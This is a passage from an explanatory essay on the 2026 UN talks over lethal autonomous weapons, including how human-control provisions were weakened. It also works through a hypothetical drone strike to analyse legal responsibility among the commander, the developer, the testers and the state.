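The most advanced international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries reached consensus. The elements are not binding, and the group left open whether a future agreement would be binding.

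An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded that the final definition likewise depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the planners identified themselves, from a class of objects within which the system picks. A system that picks within a class remains covered. This distinction is close to the one in the US directive, and it suggests that the text would not cover a strike on a bridge the commander named.

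The chair said that the adopted elements require control and human judgement and specify how people should exercise them. The July draft went further. The ICRC wrote that it contained four practical measures for human control and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version omits all four of these requirements for weapons, as well as references to ethics and to design and development.

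The two countries' diplomats also secured the removal of a provision that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Neither government responded to its request for comment. Austria's delegate later confirmed that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but did not name the delegations or the paragraphs.

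The lost provision came closest to covering the commander's choice among five plans. It might have required someone to examine the targets in the plan she chose, but she would still not have learned what was in the other 295 plans.

The word order also changed. In March, the draft referred to "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. By September, the chair and Turkey's delegate both said "control and human judgment", which makes it less clear that a human must exercise the control. Turkey put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also said that the text allows autonomous functions within mission limits that a person authorized earlier. On that reading, much of the control could consist of limits set beforehand.

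Before the treaty's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Even a large majority could not overrule the opposing countries, because the treaty's members decide by consensus.

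The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the compromise a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that, for now, armed forces remain bound by existing humanitarian law. They must also follow their own governments' requirements.

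### Who answers for a wrong simulation?

Suppose the commander approves a plan with a simulated success rate of 90 percent. The drone cannot hold its course in strong wind, but the simulator does not account for this. The drone drifts and hits a house, killing a family. Because civilians died, investigators have to ask who broke the law. If the drone had fallen into a river, the failure would mostly be a matter for engineers and contract lawyers.

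Few people argue that software can be responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed draft wording that said responsibility cannot pass to machines. Supporters of new rules worry that it may not clearly fall on any person either. Humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, but each individual involved may have made only a small mistake.

The commander had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit harm to civilians. Lawyers would normally judge her by the information reasonably available when she decided. She has a good defence if her screen showed 90 percent and nothing about wind, but a much weaker one if the forecast was 12 metres per second and the screen displayed a warning that nobody had tested the model above 8. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about the wind would rarely qualify. Amoroso and colleagues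 argue that people who knowingly accept a high error rate over many attacks can face criminal responsibility, which would shift attention from the commander to whoever approved the practice.

The case against the developer depends on what the company knew and what the government asked for. If its engineers saw the drone drift in tests and hid the results, they bear much of the blame. If the government specified a simulator without strong wind, the company can argue that it met the contract. American courts often protect contractors who followed government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

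Testers approve a model for a stated use, so someone who uses it in strong winds is at fault if it was approved only for light ones. If the testers approved it for all weather after flying only on calm days, they are at fault, though they are more likely to face discipline than a criminal trial. Annett and Giordano include the system's constraints and validation within command authority. On that view, a general who accepted the untested wind range could have to answer for it, even if he never saw the plan.

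The state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so the family's claim need not depend on identifying the one person at fault. This is the best answer to the worry that responsibility will disappear among many people. But lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable, honest mistake breaks the law at all, and government compensation does not punish anyone. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This claim seems too strong for states, which can owe compensation however little control the commander had, but more plausible for the commander herself.

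All of these arguments depend on records. Investigators would want the software version, the weights, the discarded plans, the warnings on the screen and how long the commander spent reading. The Geneva negotiators removed the reference to traceability, but a government can still require such a log in its own contracts. Without one, investigators may not be able to tell whether the commander never received the wind warning or dismissed it after four seconds.
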